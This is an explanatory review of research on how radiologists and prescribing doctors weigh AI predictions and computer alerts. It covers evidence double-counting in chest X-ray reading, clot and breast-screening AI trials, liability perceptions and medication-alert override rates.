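The economist David Grether proposed weights of this kind in 1980. Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger.

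The formula needs the right likelihood ratio, which is hard to get right because the radiologist and the AI examine the same image. Much of what raised the AI's prediction has already raised the radiologist's own estimate. The right ratio therefore compares patients with and without the condition among those whom the radiologist had already judged alike. Using a simpler ratio, which compares them among all patients, counts the shared evidence twice because it treats the AI's prediction as the result of a separate test. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

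The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without the AI. To estimate what the probability should have been in each case, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then compared versions of the formula with what radiologists actually reported. The version with the simpler ratio fit best, with a misfit score of 3.3, against 32.2 and 29.3 for two versions that allowed for the overlap.

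In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight (*b* = 0.26). They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were based on something other than the X-ray they had just read.

### One patient, worked through

Suppose 15% of all patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts one patient's chance of having it at 25%, while the AI predicts 40%. For simplicity, suppose also that the AI is well calibrated, so 40% of all patients with that prediction have the condition.

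1. The radiologist's own odds are 0.33, and the logarithm of that is −1.10.
2. The AI's 40% is odds of 0.67, while the 15% base rate is odds of 0.18. The first is 3.8 times the second, so the simpler likelihood ratio is 3.8, and its logarithm is 1.33.
3. With the estimated weights, the sum is 0.88 × (−1.10) + 0.26 × 1.33 = −0.62. That is odds of 0.54, or a 35% chance.

So the radiologist raises the estimate from 25% to 35%. Suppose this radiologist gives each of 100 patients a 25% chance of having the condition, and 25 of them have it. Suppose also that the AI predicts about 40% for 8 of those 25 and for 32 of the other 75. Of the 40 patients with that prediction, 8 have the condition, so the radiologist should have lowered the estimate to 20%.

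The AI's prediction of 40% should have lowered the radiologist's estimate, even though it is far above the average patient's risk. The shadow that worried the radiologist also raises the AI's prediction, whether or not the patient is ill. When this kind of shadow is disease, the AI's prediction tends to be higher than 40%, so 40% is mildly reassuring.

The mistake can change the patient's care. The typical radiologist in the experiment made recommendations as if a false alarm were about half as bad as a miss, which means recommending a follow-up whenever they put the chance of disease above one third. If this radiologist estimates the chance at 35% instead of 25%, they will recommend a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

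The table shows where the same radiologist would end up by making different mistakes:

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 40% | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Doesn't see it | 25% |
| Combines both readings correctly | 20% |
| Allows for the overlap, but gives the AI a weight of 0.26 | 24% |
| Ignores the overlap, with the estimated weights | 35% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight | 56% |

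If the radiologist's only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, their estimate moves from 25% to 24%. They miss some of the benefit of the AI's prediction, but it does no harm. In every case, a radiologist who makes only this mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so their final estimate is between their first one and the correct one. If that move takes them across the line between "leave alone" and "follow up", the full move would have too, so they only change decisions that they should have changed.

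Radiologists who ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's can adjust their judgment in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that whatever positive weight such a radiologist gives the AI, its advice will make the decision worse in some cases.

Training radiologists to trust an AI more can make their estimates worse, even if they give it only a quarter of the proper weight. In the last row of the table, more trust would move the radiologist's estimate from 35% to 56%, further from the right answer, because giving the AI too little weight was limiting the error from double counting.

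### How well the model fits

The real data show the same pattern as the invented case. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities after seeing it, although combining the two readings correctly would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the AI's evidence. Negative numbers in this table mean that error fell:

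| If one ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence points | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change the model predicts | Change with perfect updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and no more strongly than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.085 |

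The observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel, so the average effect was close to zero. If the radiologists had updated perfectly, their error would have fallen by about a third.

The model predicts the right direction of change in all three rows, but its estimates of the size are poor. It predicts only about a fifth of the observed improvement in the first row and about half of the harm in the last. So there is good evidence that radiologists double-count, but double-counting with these weights doesn't explain everything they did.

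The estimate that radiologists give the AI too little weight is less certain. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for over- or underconfidence, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own reading. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted much better than its rivals, though all of them fitted worse than before. Much of the apparent neglect of the AI may therefore come from using the radiologists' uncorrected probabilities. The plan the researchers registered before the experiment also did not include the analysis of the weights.

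The AI's inflated probabilities could also explain the harm. The model of radiologists' reasoning assumes that they know how often patients with a given prediction have the condition, and that they go wrong only in handling the overlap between the AI's information and their own. But a radiologist who took an inflated 40% at face value would also revise upwards when they shouldn't. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the predictions meant. Better calibrated predictions would fix the mistaken idea but do much less for bad reasoning.

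Fear of liability explains the results less well, because it might lead radiologists to revise upwards to avoid missing something, but never downwards. They did revise downwards when the AI's prediction was close to zero, and the AI helped them most in those cases.

The log-odds formula itself may be wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 Americans judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". The formula again put less weight on the AI's verdict than on the participants' own views (0.51 against 0.78), but it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in their answers.

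A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep their belief if the AI's verdict agrees with it, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that the verdict allows. Someone who gives a face a 1% chance of being over 21 and then sees "more likely over 21" would move to only about 5% under the log-odds formula, but to about 28% under this rule. Participants did make big moves like this.

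These were volunteers reacting to a verdict in words, while the radiologists saw percentages. But when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data, they found hints of the same pattern, with estimates moving most when a confident AI prediction contradicted a confident radiologist. This might help explain why the advice hurt radiologists who had been sure that a condition was absent. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are best read as a summary of average behaviour, and may be a poor guide to how a radiologist thinks.

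### Who should read which scan?

If advice makes radiologists worse on some cases, a hospital might get better results by showing it only on other cases, or by letting the AI decide some cases alone. To find the best way to divide the work, Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI's prediction. They counted the cost of each option as the harm from its wrong decisions, plus $10 for the radiologist's time if one was involved, and treated the AI's time as free. Since nobody knows the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

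For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, because a radiologist's time is worth more than the errors it would prevent. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of work would make fewer errors than having radiologists read every case unaided, and would save $4.90 a case.

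Radiologists working with the AI rarely did best, because its predictions mostly helped them in cases that didn't need a radiologist. When the AI's prediction was close to zero, seeing it helped the radiologist, but the AI alone was still more accurate, and involving the radiologist also cost money. When the AI was unsure, the radiologist alone did better than either the AI or the two together.

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone when a miss costs $10,000, because a radiologist's reading wouldn't change the decision. Radiologists should see the prediction in nearly all the rest. The argument for keeping radiologists and AI predictions apart therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, and would weaken if training could correct them.

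This calculation uses the errors that the researchers measured, so it doesn't depend on the log-odds model. It does assume that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew how the hospital had divided the work. They might not, because a radiologist who receives only the scans on which the AI's prediction was uncertain can infer that it was uncertain. The calculation also treats one condition at a time. If someone has to look at the X-ray for other reasons, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little work.

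Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) partially check this in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*. Using the data from the 159 radiologists, they trained a model to choose among the same three options for each X-ray and tested it on 65 unseen X-rays. When they treated radiologists' time as free, choosing case by case reduced the average error by about 0.025 compared with the best single policy. As they raised the price of that time, the model used radiologists less and eventually left every X-ray to the AI.

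That supports dividing the work more strongly than it supports hiding the AI's predictions. When radiologists' time was not counted, the best single policy was for them to read every case with the AI. Gao and colleagues also don't separate the cases their model gave to unaided radiologists from those it gave to radiologists with the AI. Since the AI made little difference to the radiologists' average error, a small sample could easily favour reading with or without it.

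Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, has since called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. He and the physician-scientist Eric Topol made the case in an editorial covered by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). They were looking ahead to AI systems that could handle routine tasks, prepare cases and draft reports. "We're not there yet," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

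### Limits of the experiment

CheXpert was a 2019 academic project, though the researchers say that later commercial products are similar. It can't use a patient's history, and it lists percentages without giving reasons. Newer systems work differently. For instance, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a system built on a language model and includes a prospective study in hospitals.

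Agarwal and colleagues caution that their advice to have radiologists and AI work separately may not apply to generative AI. A more accurate AI would presumably be unsure less often, so its predictions would do harm in fewer cases. But as long as the radiologist and the AI read the same image, their evidence will overlap, and a radiologist who ignores the overlap can still make mistakes.

Using an expert panel instead of biopsies as the standard affects the comparison between the AI and the radiologists more than it affects the main result, which held up under every other standard the researchers tried.

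The experiment also involved no live patients, so radiologists could not be sued for a wrong answer, and they answered by moving sliders instead of writing a report. Some participants could win $120 for accurate answers, but this did not significantly change how they used the AI.

Most participants read 60 patients' cases, which takes less than three hours at the average pace and leaves little time to learn where an unfamiliar tool tends to go wrong. In the hospital records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists used their AI tool for up to two years and changed their behaviour considerably.

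## What do radiologists do with AI in daily practice?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied hospital records of 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots. The scans date from 2012 to 2024, and 389 radiologists at eight sites of one hospital system signed the reports. The sites switched on the AI software between August 2019 and July 2022. For 53,880 scans, the records include both the software's finding and the radiologist's.

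### Agreement about blood clots

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the cases the software flagged and agreed with it in 97% of the cases where it found none. The researchers take this gap as a sign that radiologists accept the software's negative findings more readily than its positive ones.

The gap may mean less than that, because clots are rare. Out of every 1,000 scans, the verdicts were:

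| | Software flagged a clot | Software found none |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist diagnosed a clot** | 89 | 16 |
| **Radiologist found none** | 17 | 878 |

Radiologists overruled the software on 17 of the 106 scans it flagged (16%) and 16 of the 894 it passed (2%). The software flagged only 85% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed. These figures don't show whether the software influenced the radiologists, since two people reading the same scans separately could produce a similar table.

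Some of the agreement probably arose that way. The typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of scans before the alert appeared, so many may have formed a view by then. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the software arrived and 10.3% afterwards. Either the software changed few diagnoses, or it added about as many as it removed.

Other hospitals report closer agreement. In a study of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, a New York health system, radiologists agreed with Aidoc's software on 98% of negative scans and 94% of positive ones (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). According to Respiratory Therapy, the software missed 15% of confirmed clots, which radiologists found. The table above shows the same miss rate.

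### Why did radiologists reject fewer flags over time?

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the software's clot findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative findings throughout.

The fall in rejected flags could mean that radiologists have learned when to trust the software or that they have stopped checking it. Only in the first case would they still reject the false flags. The hospital has no list of which flags were false, so it can't tell the two apart.

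Some circumstances would favour either explanation. The average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, and a busier radiologist has more reason to accept a flag without checking it closely. The mix of radiologists also changed. The study counts years from the first launch in 2019, and five of the eight sites joined later, so the second year includes radiologists who were not there in the first.

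Neither explanation fits the hospital's diagnosis rate well. If the software kept flagging about 11% of scans, a drop in rejections from 30% to 12% should have added roughly two clot diagnoses, correct or not, per 100 scans. The researchers see no such rise, but the rate varies between 7% and 14% from month to month, which is enough to hide one.

The radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected flags. In the first year, the most sceptical 5% rejected at least about 65% of them. That threshold fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may have deferred too much for a while and then returned to their own judgement.

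Chance must account for part of this spread. A radiologist who read 5.4 scans a month, the median, would see about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any given flag, about 30% of those with seven flags would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more.

Experience, workload and time of day made no clear difference. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but this is one of many comparisons in the paper and is based on 45 women and 101 men, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

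### What follow-up scans can and can't settle

A second scan might show who had been right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had one within 30 days. Their percentages imply that only 74 of these patients had a first scan on which the radiologist and the software disagreed:

| First scan | Patients who returned | Both found no clot | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot |
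|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software found a clot | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |

The top row can't be reliably scored as 17 good overrides and 8 bad ones, because the 8 patients may have had a clot all along or developed one in the month after the first scan. The bottom row is even harder to interpret. Patients diagnosed with a clot normally receive blood thinners, so a clear scan weeks later is expected after both a false alarm and a correct diagnosis with successful treatment.

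The few patients who returned were probably the ones doctors still worried about, so they were more likely to have a clot than the rest. The second assessment also came from the same kind of software and another radiologist who could see its output, so it is hardly an independent reference standard.

The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, although its figures show deaths within 30 days rising from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference about five times its standard error. This rise is also weak evidence for or against the software, because far more of the later scans were of emergency department patients (75%, up from 56%) and the later period included the pandemic.

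### When only the AI suspects breast cancer

Breast screening gives better evidence about overrides, because more of the women eventually get a definite answer about whether they have cancer. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI program from Lunit each read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

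Karin Dembrower and colleagues published an analysis of those discussions in 2025. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* give the results:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
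| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |

The radiologists recalled women a third as often when the AI had flagged them as when a colleague had, but the women recalled after an AI flag were over six times as likely to have cancer. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, and that screening programmes may therefore benefit less from the software than they could.

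The 22% alone doesn't prove this. A panel that recalled only the most obvious of the AI's cases would have a high hit rate even if it had missed no cancers. Whether the claim is true depends on how many of the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and whom the panel sent home, had cancer.

The panel discussed women flagged only by the AI and women flagged only by one radiologist. It found about 10 cancers per 1,000 women in the first group and about 5 per 1,000 in the second, although it examined the second group much more closely. So a flag from the AI was at least as good a sign of cancer as a flag from a single radiologist.

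The radiologists also seem to have made little use of the absence of an AI flag. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, nearly half of all the recalls in the trial, and found 18 cancers among them. They found 80 cancers among the 330 recalls in the two rows where the AI had flagged the mammogram.

The researchers also suggest that the recall rate may be low because the AI picks up signs that are hard for a radiologist to see. A panel that finds nothing convincing in the area the AI marked isn't necessarily prejudiced against software. A small result from *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is consistent with this. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged, most of them small masses or subtle asymmetries. Seven of these dismissals came when the readers knew whether a person or the AI had made the mark, and six when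 they didn't.

The trial's team planned to look for interval cancers, which are found between screenings, to see whether the panel had sent home more women with cancer when the flag came from the AI. Meanwhile, the hospital has replaced one of its two readers with the software, according to a company announcement carried by Imaging Technology News (2024).

### How many cancers do radiologists dismiss?

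*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. The study took the old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and followed the women's records for 39 months. Google's software replaced the second human reader. Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, mostly because the two readers disagreed, pairs drawn from 22 professional readers decided afresh whether to recall the woman.

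Those pairs overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Radiologists had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening. Another 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next one, so a recall might have caught these 80 up to three years earlier. Recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the software would have caught 32% of interval cancers (those found between screenings). After arbitration, the figure was 9%, not much better than the 6% for two human readers with arbitration.

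Arbitration in the AI group spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall but dismissed about 117 cancers, including some that only the human reader had flagged. That is about 33 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. The missed cancers alone look like a bad case of under-reliance on the AI, but the avoided false alarms count too. Whether the trade was good depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy woman, and on how many of those cancers would have been easier to treat if found sooner.

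In many of the 93 cases, the software was right that the woman had cancer but wrong about where it was. Specialists had marked the cancer's position in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the software had boxed a different part of the image. A reader who inspected the box, saw nothing wrong and dismissed it had judged the box correctly, even though the woman had cancer. In 24 other cases, the software had marked only the right spot, and these are the clearest examples of readers rejecting good advice.

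Earlier mammograms may also have misled the readers. These were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the AI group's arbitration cases. Presumably a spot seemed harmless if it had looked much the same three years before. The readers also knew that their decisions would affect nobody, so real arbitrators might be more cautious.

### Warnings in the German and Swedish programmes

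In a German study called PRAIM, radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software came from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software displayed a warning with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning.

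The warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (48%), which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were for women who had cancer. The researchers plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up.

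Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag, sending 8,032 mammograms with that tag for discussion and recalling 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is 1% of the women recalled against a "normal" tag, compared with 38% of those recalled after a radiologist accepted a warning.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds for one with no tag or warning. Without the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software would have called normal. When at least one radiologist used the viewer, they found 20 among 154,891. The difference is only just larger than chance would readily produce, and the two sets of mammograms were not strictly comparable. If deference to the tag explains all of it, radiologists missed about 16 cancers that way, far fewer than the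 204 they found by accepting warnings.

Many radiologists avoided the warnings altogether by using the AI viewer only for mammograms it had tagged normal and reading the rest in their old software. They therefore went without the AI on the cases where it could have helped most. They seem to have switched mainly for practical reasons rather than out of distrust. The AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and radiologists found it easier to discuss a case when everyone had marked it up in the same program. In the group without the AI viewer, 3,140 mammograms met the criteria for a safety-net warning, but none appeared.

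Because of this switching, the AI group started with fewer suspicious mammograms. After a statistical correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, with recall rates about equal.

Another German unit, in Gelsenkirchen, tried a different program as a third reader for 15,356 women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, give totals with and without the AI, and subtracting one from the other shows what happened to the women whom only the AI had flagged. The three programmes compare as follows:

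| AI warnings about mammograms that radiologists had passed | Stockholm | Gelsenkirchen | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,886 | 861 | 2,233 |
| Warnings per 1,000 women screened | 34 | 56 | 9 |
| Share that led to a recall | 4.6% | 17% | 24% |
| Cancers found per 100 warnings | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Cancers found per 100 recalls | 22 | 7 | 38 |

After a warning from the AI alone, the Gelsenkirchen radiologists recalled women nearly four times as often as the Stockholm panel but found hardly more cancers per warning. This is evidence against the idea that the Stockholm panel missed many cancers that further tests would have found. The comparison is rough because the software differed and the Gelsenkirchen figure is based on only ten cancers. A PRAIM warning also meant only that one radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, while in the other two programmes both had.

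PRAIM's warnings were much rarer and much more often right than those in the other two programmes, and radiologists acted on a larger share of them, perhaps because they noticed that the warnings were good. It may also have helped that PRAIM's software prompted one radiologist to reconsider a decision they had just made, while the other two programmes had a panel consider the warnings.

Sweden's MASAI trial is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher scores, marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

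The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with the AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. The first group recalled 2.2% of women and the second 2.0%, and both recalled 1.5% of healthy women. The software gave about a tenth of the mammograms its top score. Since radiologists using it recalled only 2.2% of women, they must have sent home at least three quarters of those with that score. They did not lose accuracy by doing so. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that 28.3% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 24.8% in the other group.

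The final results cover about 106,000 women followed for two years. Lund University reports that doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, and the trial's aim was to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

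Radiologists in MASAI dismissed most of the AI's high scores, yet missed no more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. Group totals can't show whether they dismissed the right scores. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that her team is still studying how the AI affects radiologists' own reading.

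### Who gets the blame when a radiologist overrules the AI?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's clot findings partly because hospitals want to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. A radiologist who rejects a flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use if the flag proves right.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how much such a record might matter. They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The accounts were identical except for what they told people about the AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

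| What people learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, but half of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Overruling a correct AI flag made the radiologist look much worse than missing the same problem without AI. Agreeing with a mistaken all-clear did little or nothing to protect the radiologist from blame, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling people how often the AI raises false alarms eliminated the extra blame in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the reduction was smaller and could also be due to chance.

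The study covered only missed disease, so nobody judged a radiologist who had accepted a false flag and put a healthy patient through treatment. But missed diagnoses are the more obvious reason to sue, so a radiologist who thinks mainly about lawsuits would have grounds to accept doubtful positive flags.

An earlier experiment found a similar incentive to accept AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more kindly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, the doctor got no comparable benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

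These are laypeople's reactions to a paragraph of text, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with, and they don't show that radiologists change their decisions for fear of being sued. A pilot study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, is closer to a test of this. Six radiologists read chest X-rays with supposed AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. When a result wrongly flagged a patient, the radiologists ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan 86% of the time if they believed the hospital would keep the result on file, and about 81% of the time if they believed it would be deleted. Without any AI result, the figure was 51%. Most of the increase came from seeing the flag, and the prospect of a permanent record added a little.

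Legal pressure of this kind probably varies by country. Sweden compensates injured patients largely without requiring proof of negligence, so the Stockholm radiologists who sent home 95% of the women flagged only by the AI may have had less to fear than American radiologists.

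## Why do doctors dismiss most computer alerts?

Many doctors dismiss the warnings in their prescribing software, much as the Stockholm radiologists dismissed flags that came only from the AI. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In this literature, an "override" usually means that the doctor went ahead despite the alert, whether or not they had read it.

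Medication alerts appear when a doctor orders a drug. The software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules, then warns about a recorded allergy, an interaction with another drug, an unusual dose, or a drug that is risky for older patients or people with weak kidneys. Deterioration alerts appear when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. A model keeps recalculating the score from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Most alerts come from rules or scores like these, but in some Kenyan clinics a language model writes them.

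More recent override rates are no lower. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of them. Doctors dismiss alerts partly because there are so many. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, including more than three for every drug that doctors ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of them and gave no reason for over a third.

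### How a good alert can be wrong most of the time

Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have some condition. An alert catches 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity):

| | Has the condition | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert fires** | 16 | 98 |
| **Alert stays silent** | 4 | 882 |

The alert fires 114 times and is right 16 times, so its positive predictive value is 14%. A doctor could correctly dismiss 86% of the alerts. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because healthy patients outnumber sick ones 49 to 1. If 20% of patients had the condition, the same alert would be right two times in three.

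However, a doctor who dismissed 86% of these alerts at random would have the same override rate and would dismiss the alerts for about 14 of the 16 sick patients. To dismiss only the false alarms, the doctor needs information the software lacks or has to look at the patient again.

A second look is often worthwhile even when the alert is probably wrong. If missing the condition is ten times as bad as checking a healthy patient, the doctor should check whenever the chance of disease is above about 9%. Alerts that are right 14% of the time exceed that threshold, so the doctor should check all 114 and reject most of them, finding about one sick patient for every seven checks.

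### Were the overrides right?

One of the studies in the 2020 review covered six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, where two pharmacists independently applied written criteria to 2,448 overrides. These are its results, as *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports them:

| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of judged overrides that were appropriate |
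|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Doctors overrode kidney and dose alerts equally often, but the pharmacists approved the kidney overrides at twice the rate. Doctors accepted nearly all the alerts about older patients, and the few overrides were mostly mistakes. The dose and older-patient figures are rough because they come from only 41 and 21 overrides, respectively.

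Overriding the same type of alert can be much less justified elsewhere. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. The Boston software produced many trivial kidney alerts, about half of them for potassium and magnesium supplements. The Boston hospital had previously pruned its own alerts, but the number rose about fivefold after it switched to a commercial system. Its doctors were often right to override alerts partly because the new ones were poor.

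The share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varies even more. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that it was 3.2% in some studies and over 90% in others. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode such alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of these appropriate. Most of the others put patients at risk of serious effects, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

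Reviewers in these studies agreed closely with each other. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for dismissing an alert was "will monitor", which is acceptable if the doctor then monitors the patient.

Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the Boston units, reviewers who did not know how the pharmacists had judged each override found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The drug was definitely to blame in only 4 of the 56 injuries. The most common injury was an abnormal heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but usually causes no symptoms. The comparison may exaggerate the harm of inappropriate overrides, because doctors may make more of them with the sickest patients. The researchers adjusted for age,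 sex and organ failure, but this can correct only part of the problem.

Serious harm seems to be rare relative to the number of overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts, which identified seven adverse drug events in its sample. These events were more likely when the override was a mistake.

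Although doctors dismiss most alerts, almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) found that alerts improved prescribing. Making alerts very difficult to override would be unsafe. In one of those studies, an alert that made it nearly impossible for doctors to order a blood thinner together with an antibiotic delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

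### Ignoring an alert and rejecting it

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, meaning that doctors who get too many alerts, or irrelevant ones, stop engaging properly with any of them. Researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether fatigue was present, and that review used the number of alerts.

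Ray and colleagues argue that fatigued doctors would override every type of alert at similar rates. If the rates differ, the doctors are probably still telling alerts apart, perhaps badly. By that test, the Boston doctors were not simply fatigued, because they accepted nearly all the alerts about older patients. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of alerts that doctors handle appropriately, compared with an earlier baseline. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it separates fatigue from sensible rejection.

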